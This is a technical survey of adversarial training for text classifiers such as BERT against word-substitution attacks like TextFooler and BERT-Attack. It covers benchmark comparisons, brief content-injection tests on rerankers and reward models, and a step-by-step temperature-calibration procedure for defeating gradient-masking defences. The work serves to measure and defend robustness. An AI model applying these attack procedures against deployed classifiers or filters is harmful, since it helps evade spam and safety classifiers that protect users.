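Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, generate new adversarial examples for every batch. Their attack computes which direction of change in the text's overall vector would raise the loss, then picks the word with the largest gradient. BERT suggests replacements, and the attack chooses the one that moves the text's vector furthest in that direction. It then repeats this for further words. The attack is fast enough to run on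 every batch because it can process many texts in parallel. Meng and colleagues found TextFooler, PWWS and BAE too slow for this.

All of these methods require the defender to choose an attack in advance. The model may learn to resist the changes that attack typically makes, such as substituting rare synonyms, but remain vulnerable to other attacks. Yoo and Qi point out that most earlier studies tested their models only against the attack used in training, where some improvement is expected.

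The attack's mistakes also end up in the training data. Training on TextFooler's "surprisingly sappy motorbike", for example, would teach the model that the phrase is praise. Yoo and Qi saw signs of this with a variant of A2T that took replacements from BERT's suggestions instead of a list of near-synonyms. The variant lowered clean accuracy for both models on all four datasets, whereas standard A2T raised it in six of the eight cases. They suspect BERT's suggestions changed the meaning more often.

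### Moving the word vectors

A different family of methods skips the search for words. Inside the model, a text is a grid of numbers $X$, with one vector for each word or piece of a word. These numbers can change by any amount, so the inner step can use gradients in the same way as for images. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, credit Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2017) with the first use of this idea for text classification. The training objective becomes

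$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_F \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X + \delta), y) \right],$$

where $\delta$ is a grid of changes to add to $X$. Its size, $\lVert \delta \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The limit applies to the whole text, so the words share it between them.

The standard way to find a harmful $\delta$ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Here it climbs the loss, despite its name.) Each step applies the rule

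$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert \delta \rVert_F \leq \epsilon} \left( \delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t) \rVert_F} \right),$$

where $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$. Dividing the gradient by its own size leaves only its direction, so every step has length $\alpha$. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection: if the step ends outside the limit, the method shrinks $\delta$ until it is back on the boundary.

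For example, a $\delta$ with two entries might start at (0, 0) with a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the step is (0.018, 0.024), which has length 0.03. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, projection shrinks $\delta$ to (0.006, 0.008). Further steps can change the direction of $\delta$ but can't make it longer than 0.01.

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, while ordinary training needs only one of each per batch, so the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for language models that uses this computation more efficiently. The backward pass that computes the gradient for $\delta$ can also compute the gradient for the network's parameters with almost no extra work. Plain PGD discards the parameter gradients from the intermediate steps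 and trains only on the final point, whereas FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from all $K$ steps and then updates the model once. The effect is like training on a batch $K$ times as large, containing versions of each text at increasing distances from the original.

FreeLB also has to account for dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If different parts are off at each step of the search, each step tries to increase the loss of a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the same parts off for all the steps on a batch.

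Neither PGD nor FreeLB requires the defender to know the attack or its synonym set. But Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary language tasks, not to stop attackers. Meng and colleagues point out that work of this kind had largely ignored actual attacks on text.

### How far the search can reach

Li and colleagues later turned FreeLB into a defence by changing how far the search can move. Suppose the method drops the projection. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, and each step has length $\alpha$, so

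$$\lVert \delta_{t+1} \rVert \leq \lVert \delta_t \rVert + \left\lVert \alpha \, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t) \rVert_F} \right\rVert = \lVert \delta_t \rVert + \alpha.$$

Starting from zero, $\delta$ has a size of at most $\alpha$ after one step and at most $2\alpha$ after two. After $t$ steps,

$$\lVert \delta_t \rVert \leq t\alpha.$$

Even without $\epsilon$, the number of steps therefore limits how far the search can go. With $\alpha = 0.03$, which Zhu and colleagues used for one of their tasks, 5 steps can reach a distance of 0.15 and 30 steps can reach 0.9. Li and colleagues give 0.01 as a typical value of $\epsilon$. The first step would already exceed that limit, and the other 29 would add no distance.

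These figures are upper limits, because the search covers the full distance only if every step points the same way, and the gradient usually changes direction as the vectors move. If each step were at right angles to the total movement so far, 30 steps would reach only about 0.16. FreeLB also starts from a small random $\delta$ rather than zero, so its upper limit is $t\alpha$ plus the size of that starting point.

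Although 0.01 is a typical value of $\epsilon$, Zhu and colleagues used it for only one of the nine tasks in their main benchmark and set $\epsilon$ between 0.15 and 0.6 for the others. But they took only two or three steps. In the task with $\alpha = 0.03$, three steps from zero could reach only 0.09, while $\epsilon$ was 0.15, so the small number of steps restricted the search more than $\epsilon$ did.

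FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' version, removes the projection and takes many more steps, with 30 for short news items and 10 for long film reviews. Models trained with $\epsilon = 1$ and models trained with no limit had identical scores, as the bound implies they should if $t\alpha$ never reaches 1. Widening the search made models considerably harder to attack, but accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD, then fell. Clean accuracy was highest at 5 steps. Li and colleagues suggest that after too many steps the altered vectors no longer resemble the original text. Training with 30 steps also takes about 30 times the computation of ordinary training for each batch.

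### Vectors that belong to no word

A slightly altered word vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. A gradient step also differs from a word-substitution attack because it usually shifts every vector in the text a little, including those for "the" and "of", while the attack replaces a few words and leaves the rest unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues call their search strictly stronger than an attack on the text itself because it can make changes that no rewording could, but this is true only if it can also go far enough to reach the real substitutes. Suppose words are points in a simplified two-dimensional space, with "good" at (0, 0), "great" at (0.5, 0) and "bad" at (0, 0.4). A search within 0.1 of "good" reaches neither of the other words, so the model isn't trained on "great". A search within 0.5 reaches "great" but also "bad", and moving towards "bad" is likely to raise the loss more.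 The model would then learn to classify a point close to "bad" as positive.

The limit applies to the combined movement of all the words, so replacing several words uses more of it than replacing one. If one substitution needs a movement of 0.5, four together need $\sqrt{4 \times 0.5^2} = 1$, but 30 steps of 0.03 can cover at most 0.9.

Raina and colleagues, who propose their own method of training with a raised softmax temperature, write that researchers have blamed this mismatch with real attacks for the limited success of methods like PGD and FreeLB. Training on altered vectors can still help, because a model that keeps its label over a wide area around each text will also keep it for any real word substitutions that fall in that area. But success against altered vectors is only indirect evidence that a model will withstand altered words.

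### Searching between the synonyms

Region-based training tries to keep the search close to real substitutions. For each word, the defender lists the allowed synonyms and takes the convex hull of their vectors, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For two words, the hull is the straight line between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. In the simplified example above, the hull of "good" and "great" excludes "bad", even though "bad" is closer to "good" than "great" is.

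Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the synonyms' vectors. For a word $x_i$ with a synonym set $s_1, \dots, s_T$ that includes the word itself,

$$\hat{v}(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} \, v(s_j), \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} = 1.$$

In ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), Dong and colleagues search over the weights $w_{ij}$ instead of moving the vector directly. They produce the weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to 1. The point therefore stays inside the hull after any gradient step, so the method needs no projection.

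Most points in the hull still belong to no real word. A mixture of 40% "good", 35% "great" and 25% "fine" isn't something an attacker could write. ASCC discourages such mixtures by subtracting a penalty from the loss during the search, in proportion to the entropy of the weights:

$$H(w_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} \ln w_{ij}$$

Entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when the words have equal weight. For three words, equal weights give 1.10, while weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39. The penalty pushes the search towards real substitutions without forcing it to choose one. ASCC then trains the model to classify the original text correctly and to make a similar prediction when the vectors change.

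*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (DNE; Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) starts from random mixtures of words instead. It draws the weights in each mixture from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating positive numbers that sum to 1. One setting controls whether most of the weight tends to fall on a single word or spread across several. A gradient search then adjusts the weights to raise the loss, and the model trains on every point the search visits.

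DNE also makes random mixtures when the classifier is in use. It creates several copies of each incoming text (16 in Zhou and colleagues' main tests), replaces every word vector with a random mixture of that word's synonyms, and combines the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. If an attacker has changed "funny" to "amusing", DNE can only mix the synonyms of "amusing", which may include "entertaining" even if the list for "funny" does not. During training, DNE therefore enlarges each hull to include the synonyms of a word's synonyms, with less weight on the more distant ones. Removing this enlargement weakened the defence more than removing any other part.

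Both methods also change how the model learns its word vectors. In PGD and FreeLB, $\delta$ is separate from the vocabulary, so an update changes only the vectors of words in the text. A point in the hull combines the vectors of all the synonyms, so one update adjusts them together. Both research teams argue that this makes the vectors themselves more robust.

Each step of the search takes about as much computation as a step of PGD, since both need a forward and backward pass through the network. DNE also takes about 16 times as much computation to classify a text after training, because it classifies 16 copies instead of one.

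Both methods depend heavily on the synonym set. Zhou and colleagues build each hull from a word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors and assume that every point in it keeps the original word's meaning, but Chiang and Lee found few true synonyms among candidates from such vectors. The set also has to match the attacker's, which Li and colleagues consider an unrealistic assumption because a defender can't stop an attacker from using another dictionary. If the attacker picks a word outside the hull, the model may never have trained on anything like it.

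## How much accuracy does adversarial training save?

In the first broad comparison of defences, TextFooler cut an undefended news classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1%, and the best form of adversarial training kept it at 51.5%. In a later benchmark, similar methods gained only a few points. Much of the difference between these results comes from how the researchers set up the attacks and the training.

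### Eleven defences under the same attacks

Li and colleagues made the 2021 comparison because earlier studies had each used different attack settings, so nobody could rank the defences. They trained BERT with eleven defences and attacked each model with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. The texts were news items from AG News, which are sorted by topic and average 44 words, and film reviews from IMDB, which average 208 words. All three attacks had to stay within the limits on similarity, synonyms, changed words and queries described earlier.

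Defences that rely on a synonym set had to use a different one from the attacker's. The attacker's synonyms came from counter-fitted word vectors and the defender's from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. The two sets still overlapped, with about 70% of the words in the defender's set also appearing in the attacker's. For those words, the attacker's set contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

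The table gives the results for the methods described in the previous section. Clean accuracy is measured on the whole test set, and accuracy under attack is measured on 1,000 randomly chosen texts.

| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
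| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Every method helped against every attack, though sometimes only slightly. Under TextFooler, augmentation beat ordinary FreeLB on AG News but did much worse than FreeLB on IMDB. ASCC and DNE, which train on mixtures of synonyms, did poorly for methods designed to resist word substitution. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the methods' synonym sets differing from the attacker's. Both methods did much better when they used the attacker's set.

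The lead of FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own method, depends on the attack. Its large advantage under TextFooler clearly disappeared under BERT-Attack on AG News, where it scored 2.1 points below FreeLB. That gap could easily be chance, since a score near 40% on 1,000 texts has a margin of error of about three points.

If an attacker can use any of the three attacks, accuracy can't be higher than it is under the most damaging one. On AG News, that upper limit is 41.8% for FreeLB++ and 38.6% for augmentation. The limits differ by only 3.2 points, whereas FreeLB++ leads by 12.9 points under TextFooler. On IMDB, FreeLB++ clearly outperforms both augmentation and FreeLB under all three attacks.

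### How far the training search should reach

Li and colleagues trained classifiers on AG News with PGD and FreeLB, using different values of $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed, to measure how much this limit matters.

| Method | $\epsilon$ | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 or no limit | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
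| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 or no limit | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

For PGD, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled accuracy under TextFooler, and removing the limit added little more. Testing only at 0.01 would therefore have suggested that PGD barely works. FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler also rose steadily with $\epsilon$, but its accuracy under BERT-Attack did not improve. Its clean accuracy was lowest with no limit, although still higher than with ordinary training. Li and colleagues' summary that both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rise with $\epsilon$ is therefore too simple.

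FreeLB without a limit reached 45.8% here, compared with 51.5% for FreeLB++ in the main results. The most likely reason is that the number of steps differed.

### Why long reviews are harder to defend

All the methods in the first table except PGD scored lower on IMDB than on AG News under TextFooler. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the IMDB reviews are longer, which gives the attacker more to choose from.

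The limits on the attack only partly compensate for this. An attacker may change 10% of the words in a 208-word review, which is 20 words, but 30% of a 44-word news item is only 13 words. If $L$ is the number of words in the text, $m$ the number the attacker changes and $K$ the number of synonyms for each, the number of possible versions is

$$\binom{L}{m} K^m.$$

With 50 synonyms per word, that comes to roughly $10^{33}$ versions of the news item and more than $10^{61}$ versions of the review. A greedy attack tries only a tiny fraction of them, but the cap on queries also grows with length, from 2,200 for the news item to 10,400 for the review. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels any one of the versions it tries.

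Length can't fully explain the difference, because the two datasets also involve different tasks. A news item about football contains many words that point to sport, whereas a review's verdict may rest on a few adjectives. Short texts can be just as fragile as long ones. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) tested BERT on one-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words, and TextFooler cut its accuracy from 86.2% to 16.9%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 34.6%. On IMDB, it raised accuracy under attack from 12.4% to 34.2%, a larger gain than on the short reviews.

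### A wider benchmark with smaller gains

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) extended the comparison from Li and colleagues' one model and two datasets to four models and six datasets. Two datasets contain one-sentence film reviews (SST-2 and MR). The others require a model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), judge whether one sentence follows from another (SciTail), or choose the best answer to a common-sense question (SIQA and CSQA). The models were BERT, its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and a larger text-embedding model called BGE-M3. The researchers attacked the full test sets, using TextFooler and TextBugger on the first four datasets and TextFooler alone on the common-sense questions.

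Three of the defences, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, train on altered word vectors. TAVAT is related to the other two, but starts its search for how to alter each word's vector from a change stored for that word. On SST-2, the three defences barely helped BERT against TextFooler.

| BERT on SST-2 | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% |
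| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% |
| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% |

PGD's gain of 2.14 points under TextFooler amounts to 39 more correct answers out of 1,821 sentences. Results for other models were no more encouraging. On MR, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 3.94% to 12.85%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 6.75% to 6.29% and DeBERTa's from 9.94% to 5.35%. It made no difference to BGE-M3 on SST-2. On the common-sense questions, where TextFooler did far less damage to begin with, PGD and FreeLB changed RoBERTa's accuracy under attack by about a point or less.

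The gains were probably small partly because the search couldn't reach far. The benchmark used five steps of 0.03 from a starting change of 0.05, so the search could move no further than about 0.2 and never reached its limit of 1. The benchmark didn't test FreeLB++, which took 30 steps on AG News. It also ran the attacks with the TextAttack library's default settings, without the extra limits that Li and colleagues had imposed. The small gains show how these methods perform with a short search against a fairly unrestricted attack, and they don't contradict the results for FreeLB++.

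Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the model, attack and dataset have the same names. Bao and colleagues also attacked BERT with TextFooler on SST-2, and their undefended model kept 39.8% accuracy, compared with 6.59% in the 2025 benchmark. They trained on about 67,000 examples instead of 6,920 and used a different implementation of the attack. The 33-point difference is larger than the gain from most defences, so measuring a defence's gain requires an undefended model from the same study.

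The winning methods in the 2025 benchmark instead raise the softmax temperature during training, dividing the logits by about 10 to soften the probabilities. Under TextFooler on SST-2, BERT reached 41.63% accuracy with the method proposed by Raina and colleagues and 43.27% with a variant called TTSO++. TTSO++ adjusts the divisor to the model's uncertainty, but with two classes its formula can only vary it between 10 and about 10.35, so the two methods are nearly the same.

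These gains may not be real. A model can make up for the division during training by producing logits ten times as large. If the finished classifier then skips the division, its probabilities will be extremely close to 0 or 1. Logits of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.82, but logits of 20 and 5 give 0.9999997. TextFooler and TextBugger look for words whose removal or replacement lowers the probability, which would barely change here. An attacker can get around this by rescaling the logits before searching, a step known as temperature calibration. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* discusses the problem but doesn't mention this step when describing its attacks. Without calibration, the benchmark can't show whether the winning models are harder to fool or only make the attacker's search harder, so its ranking of the defences is provisional. The scores from 2021 need the same check, since those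 attacks also relied on the model's probabilities.

### Attacks that the model has not seen

Defenders rarely know which attack they will face. PGD, FreeLB and FreeLB++ were not trained on any of the attacks in the 2021 comparison, so their gains there are already gains against unseen attacks. Augmentation, which trains on a particular attack, gained 8.7 points on IMDB under TextFooler but only 1.6 under BERT-Attack, which suggests that it learned a fairly narrow defense.

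Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared training on altered text with training on altered vectors, using film reviews. Altered text gave more protection against attacks, while altered vectors did more for accuracy on ordinary text. The 2021 results for AG News under TextFooler fit that pattern if FreeLB represents the vector methods, but show the reverse if FreeLB++ does. How the two approaches compare therefore depends partly on how far the vector search can go.

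A clearer test is to leave some kinds of attack out of the training, as Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did with spam filters for text messages in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. Training protected the filters almost as well against unseen attacks of the same kind as those in training, but much less well against homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but have different computer codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a". Swapping them preserves a message's meaning because the text looks unchanged to a reader, but the classifier receives different characters and may split the words into unfamiliar pieces. Salman and colleagues also checked that the altered messages survived delivery to real phones. To make up for this weaker protection, they combined several differently designed models and classified a message as spam even if only a minority of the models flagged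 it. This caught more of the altered spam but also blocked more legitimate messages.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested a wider range of attacks on models that give texts a score instead of a label, including search models that rank passages and reward models that rate a chatbot's replies. Some attacks made many small edits to a text. Others, known as content injection, inserted an unrelated sentence or a copy of the search query. The table shows how often three of these attacks succeeded against a reranker, a model that orders search results, after different kinds of training.

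| Trained against | Typos and simple word edits | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Typos and simple word edits | 75.6% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Content injection | 96.2% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Four methods combined | 80.8% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Training against inserted text stopped almost all such attacks but left the reranker slightly more vulnerable to small edits. Training against small edits did nothing to stop insertions. For the reward model, however, training against insertions also cut the success rate of small edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. Training models to give paraphrases similar scores helped so little that the researchers left it out of their combined method.

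Content injection isn't a meaning-preserving attack, because an inserted sentence changes what a text says, and a classifier meant to withstand rewording can reasonably react to it. The results still show that adversarial training doesn't give models general resistance to manipulation. The swaps suggested by a language model are the closest to BERT-Attack, and they succeeded at least 90% of the time against every model, whichever training method was used.

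These high rates partly reflect an unusually persistent attacker, who could make up to 512 rounds of edits and test 256 versions in each. So many edits could also leave little of the original meaning. The number of rounds needed for success is more informative than the success rate. When a language model suggested the swaps, combined training raised that number from 49 to 83 for the reward model, so the attack took longer but still nearly always worked. When the attacker was allowed fewer attempts, the same models looked misleadingly robust.

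### Do larger models gain more?

Most of the classifiers above have fewer than a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On IMDB, the paper's main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one of the largest. But on a spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

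Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from that pool and from clean data. Attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same attack success rate, but they used more computation in total because each round required more.

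These results are far better than any for word substitution, but the attacks left the original text unchanged and only added a short string of tokens, usually nonsense words and fragments, at the end. The correct label stayed the same. Where the design of the task didn't guarantee this, the researchers checked a sample by hand. However, a reader would notice the string at once, and the attack doesn't test rewording. A model might learn to ignore odd text at the end, but it needs the words that carry a review's opinion.

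The tests with unseen attacks support this explanation. Models trained against the main attack also resisted a weaker one that added a string in the same place. When the string was placed 90% of the way through the text instead, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it was placed at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation the attacker and defender need. On the spam task, for every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. But attacking larger models took more computation, and if that trend continues, the defender could eventually have the advantage. It is an open question whether the same is true of synonym swaps and paraphrases.

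### The cost in clean accuracy

With text, adversarial training does not always lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, although it is often said to trade that accuracy for robustness. FreeLB++ raised accuracy on unaltered texts by 0.6 points on AG News and 1.1 on IMDB, while augmentation lowered it by 0.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. In the scaling study, performance on such texts usually stayed the same or improved. In the study of scoring models, the combined method slightly improved the two kinds of search model and slightly weakened the reward model.

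Other methods lowered accuracy more. ASCC lowered it by 2.2 points on AG News and 4.3 on IMDB. In tests by Bao and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points, with the largest drop on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the 2025 benchmark, PGD lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on MR by 1.5 points.

Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how many incoming texts have been altered by an attacker. Suppose a defence loses $c$ points of clean accuracy and gains $g$ points under attack. It improves overall accuracy if the share of attacked texts, $r$, satisfies

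$$r > \frac{c}{c + g}.$$

On the sentence-pair task, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs by 1.7 points and raised accuracy under TextFooler by 22.1, so it raises overall accuracy once about 7% of inputs are attacks. On IMDB, the loss was 0.2 points and the gain was 21.8, which puts the threshold below 1%. For ASCC on IMDB, in the 2021 comparison, the threshold is 32%. These thresholds assume that all mistakes are equally serious, which may be wrong for a filter meant mainly to stop attackers.

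The added training time is easier to predict. In the 2025 benchmark, PGD took 4 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, and FreeLB took 2 to 3 times as long. Neither method slows the finished classifier.

Even where adversarial training worked best, attacks still greatly reduced accuracy. TextFooler lowered the undefended AG News model's accuracy by 75.4 points. With FreeLB++, accuracy under attack was 32.4 points higher than the undefended model's, but still 43.6 points below the FreeLB++ model's own clean accuracy. On IMDB, the gain was 35.0 points and the remaining drop was 47.9, so TextFooler would still succeed on 51% of the reviews that the FreeLB++ model had classified correctly. In the 2025 benchmark, TAVAT raised BERT's accuracy under attack on SST-2 by 4.1 points, which left it 81.9 points below the defended model's clean accuracy.

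## Why can a model look robust without being so?

An attack may fail on a text because no adversarial example exists within the attack's limits, or because it searched in the wrong places. Accuracy under attack is the same in both cases. Some defences raise this accuracy mainly by hiding the signal that guides the attack's search, which researchers call gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and a better attack can find them.

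### From images to text

The problem first became well known in work on images, where attackers use the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* described several ways a defence can make that gradient useless. If the defence rounds off the pixel values, for example, most tiny changes have no effect and the gradient is zero. If it alters each image at random, the attacker gets a different gradient every time. A very long calculation can also shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous.

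Score-based text attacks such as TextFooler don't compute gradients, but they guide their search with a similar signal, the change in the classifier's probability after each edit. If the probability hardly moves, the search can't identify which edits are useful.

In a classifier with two labels, the probability of the correct one depends only on how far its logit exceeds the other:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{gap}}}$$

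Suppose a review starts with a gap of 3 and an attacker replaces three words, one at a time. The last column of the table shows the same model after its owner divides the logits by 0.01, which multiplies every gap by 100.

| Version of the review | Logit gap | Probability | Probability after dividing the logits by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| One swap | 2.0 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
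| Two swaps | 0.8 | 0.690 | 1.000 |
| Three swaps | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.000 |

The division never changes which logit is larger, so the same three swaps fool both versions. With the ordinary probabilities, the attacker can see that the first swap helps and build on it, but after the division the first two swaps seem to do nothing. A typical score-based attack skips a word if no replacement lowers the score, as Li and colleagues explain, so it would never reach the third swap.

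The rescaled probability falls slightly with each swap, but the computer rounds the difference away. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't distinguish the probability from 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, which corresponds to a gap of 0.17 before rescaling, or a probability of 0.54. The attacker therefore learns nothing until the text is very close to changing its label.

Dividing a model's logits by a temperature far below 1 makes the model overconfident, while a temperature far above 1 makes it underconfident and, with two labels, moves every probability close to 0.5.

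### Tripling the score without changing a label

Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa models trained to classify one-sentence film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The undefended model had an accuracy of 89.0% on clean text and 17.8% under TextFooler. They then lowered the finished model's temperature until its average confidence in its own predictions rose from 97.1% to almost 100%. The model still gave every text the same label, but its apparent accuracy under TextFooler rose to 54.4%. On AG News, the same change raised an undefended model's apparent accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

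To check that the search was the cause, they compared how TextFooler ranked the words for the two versions of the film-review model. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Jin and colleagues had shown that such attacks depend heavily on the ranking by making TextFooler pick its words at random.

The defence weakened other attacks to different degrees. Accuracy rose from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, but only from 31.4% to 37.7% under BAE. BAE, which had done the least damage to the ordinary model, did the most to the defended one. A reversal like this suggests that the defence has disabled particular searches without making the model much harder to fool.

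Underconfidence had a smaller effect on the film reviews, raising accuracy under TextFooler only to 21.0%, compared with 59.2% on AG News.

### How training can cause it by accident

Some training methods unintentionally have an effect similar to dividing the logits by 0.01. Raina and colleagues found this effect in Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a form of adversarial training that other researchers had designed for images. Ordinary adversarial training updates the model using one harmful version of each input, which can make the model worse on others. DDi finds several harmful versions and combines their gradients into a single update. The text version used three sets of altered word vectors and appeared to keep 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler, about three times the undefended model's score.

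The gain came from how DDi scales gradients. It divides the gradient for the model's parameters by its own length before each update, whereas ordinary training leaves the gradient alone or shortens it only when it is unusually long. With DDi's rule, the model's average confidence was 99.97%. When Raina and colleagues switched to the usual shortening, it dropped to 97.2%, close to that of the undefended model. They also added DDi's rule to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and the model appeared to keep 47.2% accuracy under TextFooler.

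A likely reason is that the gradient normally shrinks as the model becomes sure of its answers. Stretching it back to a fixed length gives texts that the model already classifies well as much influence as difficult ones, so its confidence keeps rising. (The search step in PGD also divides a gradient by its length, but it moves the word vectors and leaves the parameters alone. It doesn't make the model overconfident.)

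### Undoing the effect with calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, it is correct on 80% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.8. An attacker can recover the hidden signal by choosing a temperature that makes an overconfident model better calibrated. In the simpler of two procedures that Raina and colleagues propose, the attacker runs a set of unaltered, labelled texts through the model and picks the temperature that gives the lowest total loss:

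$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\ln p(y_i \mid x_i; T)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of text $x_i$, and $p$ is the probability after dividing the logits by $T$. Suppose an overconfident model has a gap of 300 between its logits on every text and labels 89 out of 100 correctly. Before the division, its loss on each of the other 11 is about 300. The total loss is lowest when the probability the model gives its chosen label equals its success rate of 0.89. This corresponds to a gap of 2.09, so the attacker divides the logits by about 143. After this division, a swap that narrows the original gap from 300 to 200 lowers the probability from 0.89 to 0.80, and the attacker can see that it helped.

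The attacker uses the new temperature only during the search and then submits the altered texts to the original model. Texts that fool the model at the new temperature also fool the original, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the label.

The other procedure ignores calibration and looks for the temperature at which the attack works best:

1. Attack some validation texts at temperatures of 1 and 10 to see whether raising the temperature lowers the model's accuracy. Raina and colleagues used DeepWordBug for this.
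2. Repeat the attack at other temperatures in the better direction, narrowing the range each time. This works because accuracy under attack is high at both extremes and lowest somewhere in between.
3. Run the main attack at the best temperature, and test the altered texts on the original model.

The table gives the results for TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes before and after the simpler procedure. "Fixed-length updates" refers to DDi's rule.

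| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, then made overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, fixed-length updates | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD, fixed-length updates | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
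| Augmentation with DeepWordBug | 87.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Calibration reduced DDi's apparent gain from 38.7 points to 0.6. The last three rows are more encouraging. Their gains were small, but calibration didn't change them, so they didn't depend on overconfidence. PGD and FreeLB used training settings from Li and colleagues' benchmark, which makes it less likely that their scores in that benchmark were illusory. Raina and colleagues didn't test FreeLB++, which had the benchmark's highest scores under TextFooler.

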